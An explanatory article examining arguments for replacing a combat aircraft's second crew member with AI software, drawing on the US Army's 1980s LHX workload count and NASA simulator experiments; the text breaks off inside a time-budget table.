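# Single-pilot combat aircraft with an AI assistant for sensors and weapons

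## What a second crew member does, and the case for replacing one with software

Some combat aircraft carry a second crew member, who usually works the sensors and weapons while the pilot flies. The US Air Force calls this person a weapon systems officer. In other combat aircraft, the pilot does everything alone. Since the 1980s, armed forces and manufacturers have tried to move some or all of the second crew member's work into software, leaving one pilot in charge. The term AI assistant covers any software that does this work, whether it runs sensors, sorts threats or prepares weapons.

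Supporters of replacing the second crew member with software give two main reasons. The speed argument is that combat decisions must be made faster than two people can coordinate, so software should replace one of them. The overload argument is that sensors supply more information than a human crew can process, so software must filter it and act on part of it. People often conflate these arguments, but they depend on different claims about what goes wrong in a cockpit, and one could be true even if the other is false.

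### Who does what in a two-seat cockpit

A combat crew's work divides into flight-path management, which is controlling where the aircraft goes and how fast, and mission management, which is nearly everything else: navigation, communication, sensors, defence against threats, and weapons. Traditionally the pilot manages the flight path and the second crew member manages the mission, but the roles can overlap. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* reports that the weapon systems officer in the F-15E, an American two-seat strike fighter, can fly the aircraft in an emergency and otherwise operates the mission systems. The article also reproduces a list of the skills that General Thomas Bussiere, then head of the US bomber force, thought the crew of the new B-21 bomber would need. Only one of them, airmanship, is flight-path management. The others are weaponeering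 (choosing the right weapon and settings for a target), operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, sensor management, battle management and replanning in combat.

In a night attack with a laser-guided bomb, for example, the two crew members of an aircraft like the F-15E divide the work. On the way in, the pilot follows the terrain at low altitude and keeps position in the formation. The weapon systems officer, in the back seat, checks the route and fuel against the plan and watches the radar warning receiver, which shows the type and direction of radars pointing at the aircraft. Before they reach the target area, the officer makes a radar image of it, then finds and marks the target, and the aircraft's computer uses the mark to give the pilot a steering line. Closer in, the officer points an infrared camera at the mark, compares the image with the briefing photographs and tells the pilot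 that this is the right building.

When a two-seat aircraft attacks a building with a laser-guided bomb, the pilot arms the weapon, follows the steering line and holds down the release button, and the computer drops the bomb at the calculated moment. The weapon systems officer then watches a screen to keep a laser on the building until the bomb hits, while the pilot turns away and looks outside for missiles and other aircraft. If the warning receiver shows a missile launch in those seconds, the two must decide immediately whether to break off, which would probably waste the bomb, or keep guiding it. A pilot flying alone has to do all of these tasks, several of them at the same time.

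### How crew size has changed

In the First World War many aircraft carried an observer, who scouted, took photographs, directed artillery and defended the aircraft with a machine gun. Single-seat fighters appeared once guns could fire forward through the propeller, because one man could then aim by pointing the aircraft. They also dominated daytime air combat in the Second World War. Radar brought the second seat back, because early sets gave a flickering trace that took a trained operator to read. Night fighters such as the British Beaufighter and Mosquito carried an operator, who talked the pilot towards the target. The American F-4 Phantom of the 1960s still had a second man to work its radar, and the A-6 Intruder had one for bombing at night and in bad weather.

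Digital computers then took over much of the radar and navigation work. The F-15 and F-16 of the 1970s were single-seat fighters, and one pilot in the F/A-18 that followed did the fighter work that had taken two people in the Phantom.

Two-seat fighters remained in use, however. The F-15E brought back the second seat for night attack, and the US Navy bought the larger F/A-18 Super Hornet in both one-seat and two-seat forms. Eden, in *Future cockpits*, found no clear consensus among air forces, with France flying both one-seat and two-seat Rafales and Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) flying only single-seat Typhoons. Lieutenant Colonel Rafael Ichaso, a Spanish fighter pilot, observed in the Joint Air Power Competence Centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that every Western fighter of the stealthy "fifth generation" has one seat, even for training, while a two-seat version of China's J-20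 had just appeared. By November 2026, the discussion in Britain had moved on to fighters with no crew. *RAF's Next Fighter Could Be Its Last Crewed Combat Jet* (Ryan, 2026) reported the RAF chief's view that advances in autonomous aircraft could lead to this.

### The speed argument

Set out in steps, the speed argument runs:

1. In combat, the side that sees, decides and acts sooner has a large advantage.
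2. Two people who share decisions lose time telling each other what they see and agreeing what to do.
3. Software can do the second person's share at least as well and in less time, counting the time the pilot needs to take in and check the result.
4. So one pilot with software will fight better than two people.

Official statements mostly concern the first step. Trevithick's *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that the aim was to accelerate "decision velocity". He wanted the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to run at "light speed" compared with everything around it, though not for the sake of speed itself. The manufacturer BAE Systems makes the same case for an experimental pilot's helmet in *Project Intuity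 demonstrator*, which describes "decision speed" as critical to mission success. Jennings's *BAE Systems showcases future pilot helmet technology for sixth-generation combat aircraft* (2026) connects the helmet with the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), the British, Italian and Japanese project for a crewed stealth fighter, which the British call Tempest. In *The ABC of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP)* (2026), Edgewing, the joint company designing the aircraft, gives 2035 as the target for service.

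Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force Secretary, went further at a discussion in July 2026. He said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", as Stassis (2026) reports in *'Let the AI do it'*. Kendall's condition is about the quality of the decision, but letting AI decide would also save time by removing the wait for a human answer.

The second step, about two people, gets much less attention. Kendall compares a machine with a human operator. Ichaso also writes of "critical seconds" lost to the pilot's reaction time, but the speed argument is supposed to leave the pilot in the aircraft. If human reaction time is the problem, removing the back-seater solves only part of it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, expect the pressure to remove people to continue. As AI speeds up combat, they write, commanders may come to see the human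 as a "temporal bottleneck" and try to reduce human input altogether.

### The overload argument

The overload argument has a similar shape:

1. Sensors and data links supply more information than the people aboard can take in during the time they have.
2. What they miss, or notice late, costs them targets or lives.
3. Software can filter and combine the information so that the work left over fits one person.
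4. So software should do this work, and a second person is unnecessary.

Senior RAF pilots told Eden that early in the Typhoon's service its pilots risked "helmet fires", their name for being swamped by sensor data while trying to fly and fight. Better displays, new systems and training reduced the problem without adding a second seat. Jacob Greene, a human factors engineer at BAE Systems, told Eden that overload is a real threat for the next aircraft too. He proposed an "intelligent agent" that works out which information is valuable and how to present it. He thought this should reduce the burden, provided the pilot trusts the agent.

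Manufacturers and officials were still saying much the same in 2026. In BAE Systems' *Future of fighter pilot helmet technology to be unveiled at Farnborough* (2026), Andrew Macklin-Smith, who runs the helmet display business, said future pilots will have to process more information from more sources than ever before. Cropsey, at the conference where he asked for decision velocity, said a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. The Strategist's *The artificial intelligence 'backseater' in future air combat* (2021) had already proposed more directly that software fill the second seat. It argued that AI would give the F-35's lone pilot a back-seater to integrate the sensor data, an extension of what engineers call sensor fusion.

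Air forces create part of this workload themselves. Cropsey was talking about collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that fly with a crewed one and take orders from it. Trevithick noted that proposals have ranged from three to eight of them for each crewed fighter. An assistant that saves a pilot some work on the radar may therefore only offset the added work of commanding drones, without making up for the missing second crew member.

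The first two steps also fit the opposite conclusion, so the case for software depends on the third. If there is too much for one person to take in, an air force can add a second person. Ichaso drew this inference from the two-seat J-20, writing that, given the complexity of current operations, the next generation of fighters "may benefit from a Weapons System Officer".

### Weight, cost and people

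Designers have other reasons to want one seat. A second cockpit needs its own ejection seat, displays, oxygen and cooling, and often takes up room that could hold fuel. The two-seat Super Hornet, for example, carries less internal fuel than the single-seat version. Lucy Crabb, another BAE Systems engineer, told Eden that a "virtual back-seater" could reduce an aircraft's size and weight. She seems to have meant a colleague on the ground at least as much as software, since she added that the arrangement would need strong communication between the two operators.

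A second crew member also costs money to train and pay, and is one more person to rescue if the aircraft goes down. Removing one would help with a pilot shortage in an aircraft such as the B-2 bomber, where both crew members are pilots. Removing a weapon systems officer does not free a pilot, although air forces recruit both from much the same pool of candidates.

These motives can justify less capable software than the speed and overload arguments can. An assistant only as good as a human crew member, or even slightly worse, might still be worth having if it made the aircraft smaller and cheaper.

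### Advising, acting with consent, acting alone

How much work an assistant can save the pilot depends on what it may do without asking. If a missile is coming from behind, an assistant that only advises shows the pilot the threat and recommends a turn and flares, and the pilot does both. One that acts with consent prepares the flares in the right pattern and waits for the pilot to press a button. One that acts alone releases them and tells the pilot afterwards. The last two arrangements are already ordinary for releasing flares. The AN/ALE-47, a common American flare and chaff dispenser, has a semi-automatic mode that waits for the crew's consent and an automatic mode that does not.

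The same aircraft can mix all three. Ichaso pointed out that flight-control software already overrides a pilot who is about to exceed the aircraft's limits. He could imagine an assistant that warned, diagnosed threats and handled countermeasures, but found it hard to imagine one that fired missiles without human authorisation. For Tempest, the missile maker MBDA is developing software meant to find the best response to a threat and the best moment for it, which it calls effects optimisation. MBDA's vice-president Chris Allard said in BAE Systems' *Team Tempest* (2026) that the company has tested the software with an operator in the loop.

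If the case for an assistant rests on pilot overload, software that only advises can mostly meet it by filtering information. If the case rests on speed, the software has to act alone, because waiting for consent keeps the pilot's reaction time in the sequence. The risks also differ. Wood and colleagues associate software that advises with over-reliance, and software that selects and engages targets by itself with unreliability.

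### Premises that tests could refute

Software may only change work into monitoring, though both arguments assume that it removes work. Workload is how much tasks demand of a person relative to what that person can supply. Overload occurs when tasks due at the same time require more seeing, hearing, thinking or moving than one person can manage. An assistant that tunes the radar frees the pilot's hands, but the pilot still has to notice what it has done and decide whether it makes sense. The US Army analysts Hickman, Armstrong and Clesk (1985) warned in *Light Helicopter Family Trade-Off Analysis* that giving a pilot more information might only shift effort from manual to mental work. Their study of a highly automated helicopter predicted overload for a crew of one but not for a crew of two.

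A pilot who monitors an automated system can lose situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley defines as perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Even with a perfect display, a pilot can fail to understand the situation or project what will happen next. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or missing something because the machine did not report it, without checking other evidence. The out-of-the-loop problem develops more slowly. A person who has left a task to a machine loses track of the task's state and eventually loses the skill to do it, so they are slow to take over when the machine fails.

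The speed argument also assumes that checking software takes less time than talking to a colleague, which can be tested by timing both. Software is quicker only if it can compute an answer and the pilot can check it in less time than a colleague needs to work out an answer and say it. Computing time is often close to zero, so the result depends mainly on how long the pilot's check takes. To use invented figures, a colleague who identifies a radar in three seconds and reports it in two is faster than an instant display that the pilot needs six seconds to verify. The pilot can skip the check, as pilots often do with a colleague they trust. The software is then much faster, but the pilot won't catch its mistakes.

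Timing a crew's conversation also doesn't capture its purpose, which is partly to decide how, or whether, to attack. After the 2011 air campaign over Libya, a senior pilot of the RAF's two-seat Tornado told Eden that crews had regularly discussed how best to engage a target. He thought the most significant occasions were when the formation talked it over and decided not to release its weapons.

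## The US Army's 1983–1985 count of one pilot's tasks in a scout-attack helicopter

Between 1983 and 1985 the US Army counted the tasks a pilot would perform in a planned scout-attack helicopter, to find out whether one person could do the work of two. The helicopter was part of the Light Helicopter Family, or LHX, a plan to replace the Army's ageing light helicopters with two new types, one for transport and one for scouting and attack. The scout-attack type would find enemy tanks, fire on them and pass targets to other aircraft, flying among trees and hills by day or night.

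The Army wanted the scout-attack helicopter to have a crew of one. Key and Aiken (1984), in *Aircrew-Aircraft Integration*, pointed out that this would make the same person responsible for managing both the flight path and the mission. Engineers had studied helicopter handling in aircraft with two crew members, where the pilot only had to fly. Psychologists had separately studied cockpit controls and displays. Neither group had said much about one person doing both jobs.

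### Why the Army wanted one pilot

The Army was interested in a single-pilot cockpit partly because it could save money. According to GAO's *Issues Concerning the Army's Light Helicopter Family Program* (1986), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, one contractor attributed 10 percent of the expected savings in operating and support costs to the single-pilot cockpit. Another thought it would cut total operating and support costs by about a quarter. The Army also hoped for a lighter helicopter that made a smaller target. It no longer expected to need fewer pilots in total, but the same number of pilots could fly more missions.

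The Army also told GAO that two crew members might not have time to coordinate while the scout-attack LHX was exposed to the enemy. It assumed that the helicopter could show itself for only 10 seconds at a time, against 30 for the Apache, then its most advanced attack helicopter. Ten seconds is too short for a person to search for targets by hand, so the search had to be automatic. But the plan was for the helicopter to rise, search and store what its sensors found, drop back behind cover while the crew selected a target, and rise again to fire. This weakens the Army's argument about coordination, because two people have most to discuss when selecting a target, and they would do that outside the 10 seconds.

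### What "full automation" included

In the human-factors volume of the Army's trade-off study, Hickman and colleagues listed the functions they thought critical for a one-person crew. The helicopter would navigate automatically, follow the terrain and avoid obstacles. It would detect, track and recognise targets, analyse threats and manage the response to them. The pilot would give it spoken commands, and linked controls would coordinate the flight path, engine and weapons. A helmet display would give the pilot a wide field of view. The list ended with "artificial intelligence concepts", which the study illustrated as an interface between the pilot and the automated functions.

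In this scheme the pilot managed the systems and still made the final decision to attack. Hickman and colleagues did not expect software to take over target recognition completely, so a person would have to confirm that a target was the enemy. They also doubted that accurate terrain-following or reliable speech recognition would be ready in time for the LHX, which made "full automation" a best case.

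### How the count worked

The Army's aviation development command asked for the count on 7 July 1983 and wanted an answer by 1 September. A small team did the first version by hand in six weeks, then moved it to a computer. The computer version, by Aldrich, Craddock and McCracken (1984), became an annex to the study by Hickman and colleagues.

The team started with 24 mission profiles, covering 12 missions each set once in Europe and once in the Middle East. The setting made no difference at their level of detail, so they kept the European set. They divided each mission into phases and each phase into segments, starting a new segment wherever the crew's activity changed significantly. There were too many segments to analyse, so they chose a sample, partly by how likely and how serious an overload seemed. The sample therefore leans towards the hard parts of a flight. After adding alternative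 methods and removing duplicates, they had 29 segments.

They then broke the segments into 58 functions, such as hovering behind cover or tracking a target, and broke each function into tasks. They described each task with a verb and an object, such as "align reticle" (the reticle is the aiming mark in a sight). The team estimated how long each task took, using studies of existing helicopters where they could. They also scored each task's demands on sight, hearing, thought and movement, which they called the visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor components of workload.

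| Component | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Monitor or scan | Align or aim | 7: read or decode text |
| Auditory | Notice a sound | Tell sounds apart by their pattern | 4 |
| Cognitive | Respond automatically | Encode, decode or recall | 7: estimate or calculate |
| Psychomotor | Press a button | Adjust continuously, as with flight controls | 7: type on a keyboard |

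A computer program placed the tasks on a timeline in steps of half a second. A flying task was always running, and up to two others could run alongside it, one supporting task, such as checking the aircraft's systems, and one combat task, such as tracking a target. At each step the program added up the tasks' scores separately for each component. The team judged that a person could handle at most 7 in any component, so it counted a total of 8 or more as an overload. Because the components were counted separately, a pilot who reached 7 in sight, thought and movement at the same moment was not counted as overloaded.

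The team counted an overload once, however long it lasted, and counted another only when the tasks, the totals or the equipment involved changed. The final figures therefore show how many overloads occurred but not how much of the flight they took up.

One of the 29 segments is an attack on another aircraft from behind cover. The pilot hovers out of sight, then climbs until the helicopter's sensor can see over the cover, while steering the sensor to put the reticle on the target. Climbing and aiming each score 4 for movement, because the pilot must continuously adjust the flight controls for one and the sensor control for the other. The total of 8 is an overload. In a crew of two, the pilot climbs and the copilot aims, so each scores only 4. The lone pilot had 14 overloads in this segment, which together filled about a third of its six minutes, while the crew of two had none.

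### What the count found

| | One pilot | Two crew |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with an overload, no automation | 29 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Overloads, no automation | 263 | 43 |
| Times the visual total passed the limit | 79 | 24 |
| Times the auditory total passed the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Times the cognitive total passed the limit | 54 | 17 |
| Times the psychomotor total passed the limit | 205 | 15 |
| Automation features proposed | 28 | 10 |
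| Segments with an overload after automation | 2 | 0 |

The component figures add up to more than the number of overloads because one overload can pass the limit in several components at once.

Adding a second crew member removed 84 percent of the overloads. Of the 43 that remained, 40 fell on the copilot, largely because the team assigned the flying to the pilot and nearly everything else to the copilot. A real crew could have shifted some of the copilot's work to the pilot in quiet moments.

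In this count, the lone pilot mainly had too much to do by hand. Movement accounted for 205 of the 338 times that a total passed the limit, far more than sight or thought. Adding a second person cut the movement figure by 93 percent and the other two by about 70 percent. Software that only filters information would have left much of the lone pilot's overload in place. The features the team found most useful for one pilot included an automatic hover, needed in 20 segments, and automatic alignment of the sight, needed in 14.

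For a crew of two, the most useful features were those that helped find and track targets. Ten features removed all of the crew's overloads, and none of them automated the flying. Aldrich and colleagues concluded that the LHX would need automation whether it had one seat or two.

### The two segments that automation did not fix

The study gives three different accounts of where the automated helicopter still overloaded its lone pilot. Hickman and colleagues named air-to-air combat and reconnaissance in the abstract, but air-to-ground target engagement and reconnaissance in the body. In the annex they named bomb damage assessment (judging what an attack has destroyed) and "holding checks". Bomb damage assessment belongs to the reconnaissance phase and holding checks to the air-to-ground target engagement phase, so in the body they were probably naming the phases. The abstract's mention of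 air-to-air combat looks like a mistake.

The difference matters because holding checks are not combat. The pilot hovers behind cover while checking life-support and personal equipment, and Aldrich and colleagues noted that the pilot could put these checks off until the flying was easier. The remaining overload occurs during bomb damage assessment, when the pilot has to estimate how many targets are out of action while monitoring the automatic hover. They found no feature that would remove this overload, short of software that could tell a destroyed target from a working one.

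By this count, full automation nearly made one pilot enough, but the team still did not support a single seat. They would have accepted one only if the Army dropped bomb damage assessment from the helicopter's missions and all 28 features worked with extraordinarily high reliability. When a feature failed, the pilot would have to do its work by hand and would face the original overloads again.

Hickman and colleagues found that an early draft of the Army's requirements lacked several of the automation features that the count assumed. Their preliminary review predicted overloads in several critical segments. GAO reported that by 1986 the Army was willing to consider giving the missions with the heaviest workload to the Apache, to make a single pilot acceptable in the LHX.

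### Weaknesses of the method

The analysts scored all the tasks by judgement, and two experts reviewed the scores. The team had no time to test whether other people would give the same scores. The scales put tasks in order of difficulty, but a task that scores 4 is not necessarily twice as hard as one that scores 2, so it is unclear what a sum of scores means. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledged all of this, and said that only expert opinion supported the limit of 8.

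The result depends heavily on the chosen limit. Flying by hand and steering a sensor each score 4 for movement, so doing both at once totals 8, exactly the limit. If the team had set the limit at 9, the overload in the example above would disappear. Still, it is reasonable to think that such tasks interfere with each other. Key and Aiken described an experiment by the manufacturer Sikorsky in which typing with one hand worsened flight-path control with the other, and flying worsened the typing.

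The scale probably explains the absence of auditory overloads. The highest score for a single task was 4, so a pilot could reach 8 only by doing two of the hardest listening tasks at once, or three tasks together. Yet Hickman and colleagues thought that communication alone could threaten to overload a lone pilot on many missions. They cited an evaluation in which a crew spent 56 percent of its mission time on some kind of communication.

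The results also depended on how the scores were added up. The first version, done by hand in 10-second blocks, showed overloads for a crew of two in 22 of the 29 segments. The computer version, which used nearly the same scores in half-second steps, showed them in 15.

Other choices made the count too low. The team left out equipment failures, poor visibility and enemy countermeasures. They used generous task times and moved supporting tasks into quiet periods where possible. They also extended the flying time to fit in the other tasks, so in some cases the helicopter hovered in view of the enemy for 40 seconds, when the Army's limit was 10. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledged that the model did not account for time pressure.

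For this reason the count is almost no help in judging the speed argument. Besides leaving out time pressure, it appears to leave out the work of coordination, because the two-crew version divides up the lone pilot's tasks without adding any for talking to each other. It also doesn't measure performance. Overloads were calculated by adding up numbers, so the count cannot show whether a real pilot would have missed a target, hit a tree or done one task a few seconds later.

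Some later readers overestimated how much evidence the count provided. Mislick (1988), in *A Comparative Analysis of Tilt Rotor Aircraft Versus Helicopters Using Simulator Results*, attributed the totals of 263 and 43 to an Army study and the figures of 29 and 15 to a separate Air Force study, which he said had reached the same conclusion. Both pairs come from the Army's count.

### Weight, survival and training

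Hickman and colleagues expected a single-seat LHX to be about 15 percent lighter than a two-seater with similar speed and endurance. Elsewhere they put the difference at 600 to 750 pounds, only 7 to 9 percent of the Army's weight goal of about 8,500 pounds. They thought even this difference might be too high, since a lone pilot would need more equipment and armour. A lighter airframe would cost less to build, but the extra sensors, computers and testing would use up part of the saving. Overall, they estimated that a single-seater would cost "somewhat less".

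In the trade-off study's modelling, the two-seater was about 25 percent more survivable against all the threats in the model, although the Army had hoped that a smaller helicopter would survive better. Hickman and colleagues attributed this to crew redundancy, which presumably means that one person can fly home if the other is hit. To provide the same benefit, an AI assistant would have to be able to fly the helicopter, not just run its sensors and weapons.

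Training was another reason to have two seats. New Army pilots left flight school about 75 percent ready for operations and learned the rest by flying with experienced pilots, which a single-seat helicopter would make impossible. According to historical work cited in the study, a pilot new to combat who flew alone had less than an even chance of surviving the first engagement. In a two-seater with an experienced partner, the newcomer's chances were about the same as the partner's. Software that only takes over tasks could not easily provide this benefit, because much of it comes from the partner's judgement.

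The researchers also interviewed pilots of the single-seat F-15 and F/A-18, who said it was almost impossible to learn everything their systems could do. F-15 pilots usually became skilled in only three or four radar modes. One pilot could manage these aircraft partly by leaving some of their capabilities unused.

### Accidents in one-seat and two-seat aircraft

The Army had no single-seat scout or attack helicopters, so Hickman and colleagues used accident figures from Navy jets. The two-seat F-4 had 2.77 accidents per 100,000 flying hours over its lifetime, and the single-seat F-8 had 4.79. Among attack aircraft, the two-seat A-6 had 1.52 and the single-seat A-7 had 2.66. In both pairs the single-seater's rate was about 1.7 times as high. Pilot error caused 5 accidents in the A-6 and 41 in the A-7.

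These figures are weak evidence about crew size. The F-4 and A-6 had two engines, while the single-seat F-8 and A-7 had one, so an engine failure was more likely to destroy the single-seaters. The aircraft also differed in age, handling and missions, and Hickman and colleagues warned that differences in mission and environment ruled out a simple comparison. The pilot-error figures are totals, which mean little without the hours each type flew. The study's explanation is still plausible. Many accidents involved a pilot who failed to notice an emergency or reacted too late, and a second person might have caught the problem.

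### The risk of choosing wrongly

Hickman and colleagues argued that a single-seat LHX was the riskier design, regardless of the exact number of overloads. If one pilot turned out to be too few, the Army would have to stop the programme and redesign the helicopter. With a two-seater, it could fill the second seat's space with fuel, equipment or weapons if it later found that one pilot was enough. They therefore recommended waiting until full simulations were complete before choosing the number of seats. If the technology was not ready by then, they favoured starting with two seats and moving to one later.

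## Simulator flights with one and two pilots, and the Army's choice of two seats

The Army had predicted 263 overloads for one pilot and 43 for a crew of two from lists of tasks, without any test flights. Simulators offered a better test. In 1985 Hickman and colleagues reported a trial in which four Army pilots flew alone in a virtual cockpit. A larger pair of experiments followed at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. In the first, test pilots flew the same tasks with and without a copilot.

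### Four pilots in a virtual cockpit

An Air Force laboratory in Ohio ran the 1985 trial, mainly to find out how wide a helmet display a lone pilot would need. The helmet showed computer-drawn terrain, instruments and targets, and a sensor tracked the direction of the pilot's head. The pilot selected a missile or marked a target by turning his head to move a crosshair over it. The four pilots had four to thirteen years of helicopter experience. One of them, Captain Loran Haworth, later led the report on the NASA experiments.

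After about an hour's practice, each pilot flew 24 five-minute sorties. In each sortie, he had to follow a steering command to an enemy tank and destroy it. Three missile sites, an anti-aircraft gun and a Soviet Hind attack helicopter were also in the area, in different places each time. If the pilot shot down the Hind, another appeared about five seconds later. The experimenters also read out letters over the headset, and the pilot had to press a switch to show whether each letter belonged to a set he had memorised.

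The pilots could fire weapons by voice command, but in several engagements the command did not work. They then had to switch to a backup control in the middle of an attack, and their stress rose at once. Hickman and colleagues did not reject speech control, but concluded that for critical systems it must work "the first time and every time". The technology was far from that reliable. In a laboratory test described in an annex to their study, a speech recogniser that had reached 99 percent accuracy in quiet conditions reached only 33 percent in recorded helicopter noise. Training it in the same noise raised the figure to 78 percent.

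A second danger came from missiles that the pilot had to guide all the way to the target. In many of the attacks on tanks, another enemy shot the pilot down while he was guiding a missile. A second crew member could have fired the gun at that enemy. Hickman and colleagues suggested sending a second helicopter for protection or using "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch. Such missiles help a lone pilot a great deal, even without an AI assistant, because they remove one of the tasks that occupy him.

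Hickman and colleagues also expected that, as equipment failed, a lone pilot would have to abandon a mission earlier than a crew of two. Software could compensate for some failures by reassigning tasks among the remaining equipment, but not for all. Their expectation was a judgement about the design, and they wanted later simulations to test both the pilot and the equipment to the point of failure.

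The pilots all flew the virtual cockpit alone, so the study's only comparison between one and two people comes from their estimates. With the displays of the Cobra, an older attack helicopter, they thought a lone pilot could do 35 percent of a mission's tasks and a crew of two 60 percent. With modern screens, the estimates were 54 and 78 percent. By these estimates, adding a second person to a cockpit with the old displays helped slightly more than replacing the displays with modern screens. The pilots expected a still larger improvement from a wide helmet display like the one they had just used.

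The estimates are the opinions of four people, and the simulation was crude. The helicopter handled oddly, a few lines represented the terrain, and the pilots were still getting better at destroying enemies during the trial. No objective measure of performance differed with display width, probably because flying was so hard with every display. The trial showed ways a lone pilot could be killed, but it is poor evidence of how often this would happen in a real helicopter.

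### How the SPACES experiments worked

The NASA experiments were called SPACES, for single-pilot advanced cockpit engineering simulation. *Advanced Helicopter Cockpit and Control Configurations for Helicopter Combat Mission Tasks* (Haworth, Atencio and colleagues, 1987) describes both. Army researchers used the Vertical Motion Simulator at Ames, a cockpit on a large moving frame that lets the pilot feel the aircraft climb, drop and turn. The simulated helicopter flew like a Black Hawk, the Army's standard transport. It had a moving map, a touchscreen and a transparent display in front of the pilot for flight and weapon information. The researchers had planned to add speech control, but technical difficulties stopped them.

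The mission took about 20 minutes. The pilot left a refuelling point, flew low between waypoints while avoiding enemy fire, scouted an area and attacked a ground target. After assessing the damage, he received a radio warning of an enemy helicopter and fought it. Low cloud and poor visibility kept him near the ground. The researchers changed the route, the radio messages and the enemy's positions between runs so that a lone pilot would not know from earlier runs what to expect.

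In SPACES I, the first experiment, the pilots flew both alone and with a copilot. The copilot was an experienced Army aviator who sat in the control room, watched the cockpit and the outside view, and talked to the pilot. He managed the mission, so the pilot only had to control the flight path. A pilot flying alone did both jobs, so he also navigated, talked on several radio channels, avoided threats, chose a firing position, and selected and fired the weapons.

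The pilots tried 20 control settings, which determined how the helicopter responded to the stick and what it did by itself. A setting might hold the altitude, heading, airspeed or position over the ground, or coordinate the controls in a turn. In SPACES II, the second experiment, the pilots flew without a copilot and tested the two best settings from SPACES I and two new ones.

After each part of the mission the simulation paused, and the pilot gave a Cooper-Harper rating, a score from 1 (best) to 10 (worst) for how hard the helicopter was to control. Anything under 3.5 counted as satisfactory. The pilots also rated their workload on two scales. One, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, covers time pressure, mental effort and stress. Both workload scales correlated strongly with the Cooper-Harper ratings (0.75 and 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so a poor handling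 score usually went with a heavy workload.

All the ratings came from the person flying, so SPACES measured how much harder it is to fly when the same person also runs the mission. It did not measure the copilot's workload. This favours the crew of two, because in the Army's earlier count nearly all of that crew's overloads fell on the copilot.

### Low-level flight and hovering

A second person helped most in low-level flight, which the pilots flew at 60 knots (about 110 kilometres an hour) and no higher than 50 feet. Across the control settings in SPACES I, pilots flying alone gave ratings that averaged 2.2 Cooper-Harper points worse than those from pilots with a copilot. That difference would turn a 3, which is satisfactory, into a 5.2, which means the aircraft needs improvement.

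Automation closed part of the gap between one pilot and two. Ten of the settings used a control system that could hold the helicopter's speed. All ten were satisfactory with a copilot on board, but the only one satisfactory for a lone pilot had all five automatic aids switched on. Automatic altitude hold was especially useful because it freed the pilot's left hand for other work and kept the helicopter from sinking into the ground when he looked away. Haworth and colleagues expected automatic avoidance of obstacles to the side to help further, but they did not have it to test.

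Hovering gave a similar result. The pilot had to hold the helicopter still, sometimes in wind and turbulence, while typing a report on a keyboard. In SPACES II, none of the control types was satisfactory for this unless the helicopter held its position automatically. Haworth and colleagues thought that position hold and a second crew member had a similar effect on the handling ratings. In this task, automation replaced a person by managing the flight path, which left the pilot to do the mission work. Most proposals for an AI assistant would instead have it do mission work while the pilot flies.

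The simulated position hold was probably more accurate than any real system of the time. No single control setting suited the whole mission. In SPACES II, automatic speed hold made low-level flight easier but aiming harder, because the helicopter tilted to correct its speed while the pilot was trying to keep it pointed at the target. Haworth and colleagues concluded that the controls would have to change during flight to match the task. A lone pilot would have to remember to make each change unless it were automatic.

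### Ground attack and air-to-air combat

The copilot made much less difference in combat. To attack, the pilot rose from cover and turned towards a ground target. He had to keep the aiming mark within one degree of the target for a second, then within three degrees for two more seconds, before the missile could launch. If he stayed in view too long, an anti-aircraft gun shot him down. A lone pilot's ratings in this task were only slightly more than half a point worse than with a copilot.

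Haworth and colleagues offered two explanations. The pilot had to point the helicopter at the target, so he could not hand all of the targeting to a copilot. The displays may also have let him work faster and better "without the interference of verbal crewmember input". The second explanation is the most useful part of their report for the speed argument, but they offered it only as a possibility and did not time the conversations.

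The displays also made the lone pilot's task easier than it would be in combat. In SPACES I the map showed the enemy's position continuously, so he could plan where to fire from before he left cover. In a real helicopter, he would need sensors, another aircraft or another observer to find the enemy first. In SPACES II the enemy appeared on the map only when each side could see the other, and the fights became more dynamic. But SPACES II had no crew of two, so it did not test whether a copilot would have helped more under those conditions.

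A second pilot made little difference in the air-to-air fights, which usually ended less than 20 seconds after the pilot could see the enemy helicopter. A copilot could say where it was at first, but the fight soon moved too fast for him to help. A lone pilot had only a rough location from the radio and had to find the enemy himself. In both cases the pilot ignored everything except the target. He tried a missile first and switched to the gun when he could no longer hold the aim a missile needed.

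Haworth and colleagues called both kinds of attack "essentially single-pilot tasks", partly because there was so little time to coordinate. This supports the speed argument's second step, that talking takes time a crew may not have. But the lone pilot's ratings were still slightly worse. The copilot contributed almost nothing when time was shortest, but there is no sign that he made things worse overall. The speed argument holds only if one pilot with software can beat two people, and SPACES did not test this because it gave both crews the same cockpit.

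The pilot could also safely drop his other tasks only because little else was happening. In the virtual cockpit, where several enemies were active at once, pilots who concentrated on one enemy were shot down by another. A 20-second fight is also only a small part of a 20-minute mission. Before the fight, someone has to navigate, listen to the radio and get the helicopter into position, and a lone pilot's flying suffered most during those tasks.

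The workload ratings fit this account. The pilot's workload differed significantly from one part of the mission to another when the pilot flew alone, but not with a copilot. The copilot had reduced the peaks in workload, which matters more to a pilot near the limit than a lower average would.

SPACES has its own weaknesses as a test of crew size. The copilot could not point at anything in the cockpit or take the controls. The pilots had little chance to practise each run, which made the ratings more scattered than usual but perhaps more realistic. A rating of how hard the helicopter was to control also does not show which crew would have won more fights.

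### A time budget for a 20-second fight

Adding up the time each step takes shows what software would have to do to save time in a fight like this. Suppose a crew of two meets an enemy helicopter and has 20 seconds to launch a missile. The copilot spots the helicopter and tells the pilot, who decides to fire, turns and aims. The three seconds of steady aim in the table come from SPACES, and the other values are invented for illustration.

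| Step | Two people | One pilot, quick check | One pilot, slow check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the enemy | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Tell a colleague | 4 s | none | none |
| Check the software | none | 2 s | 6 s |
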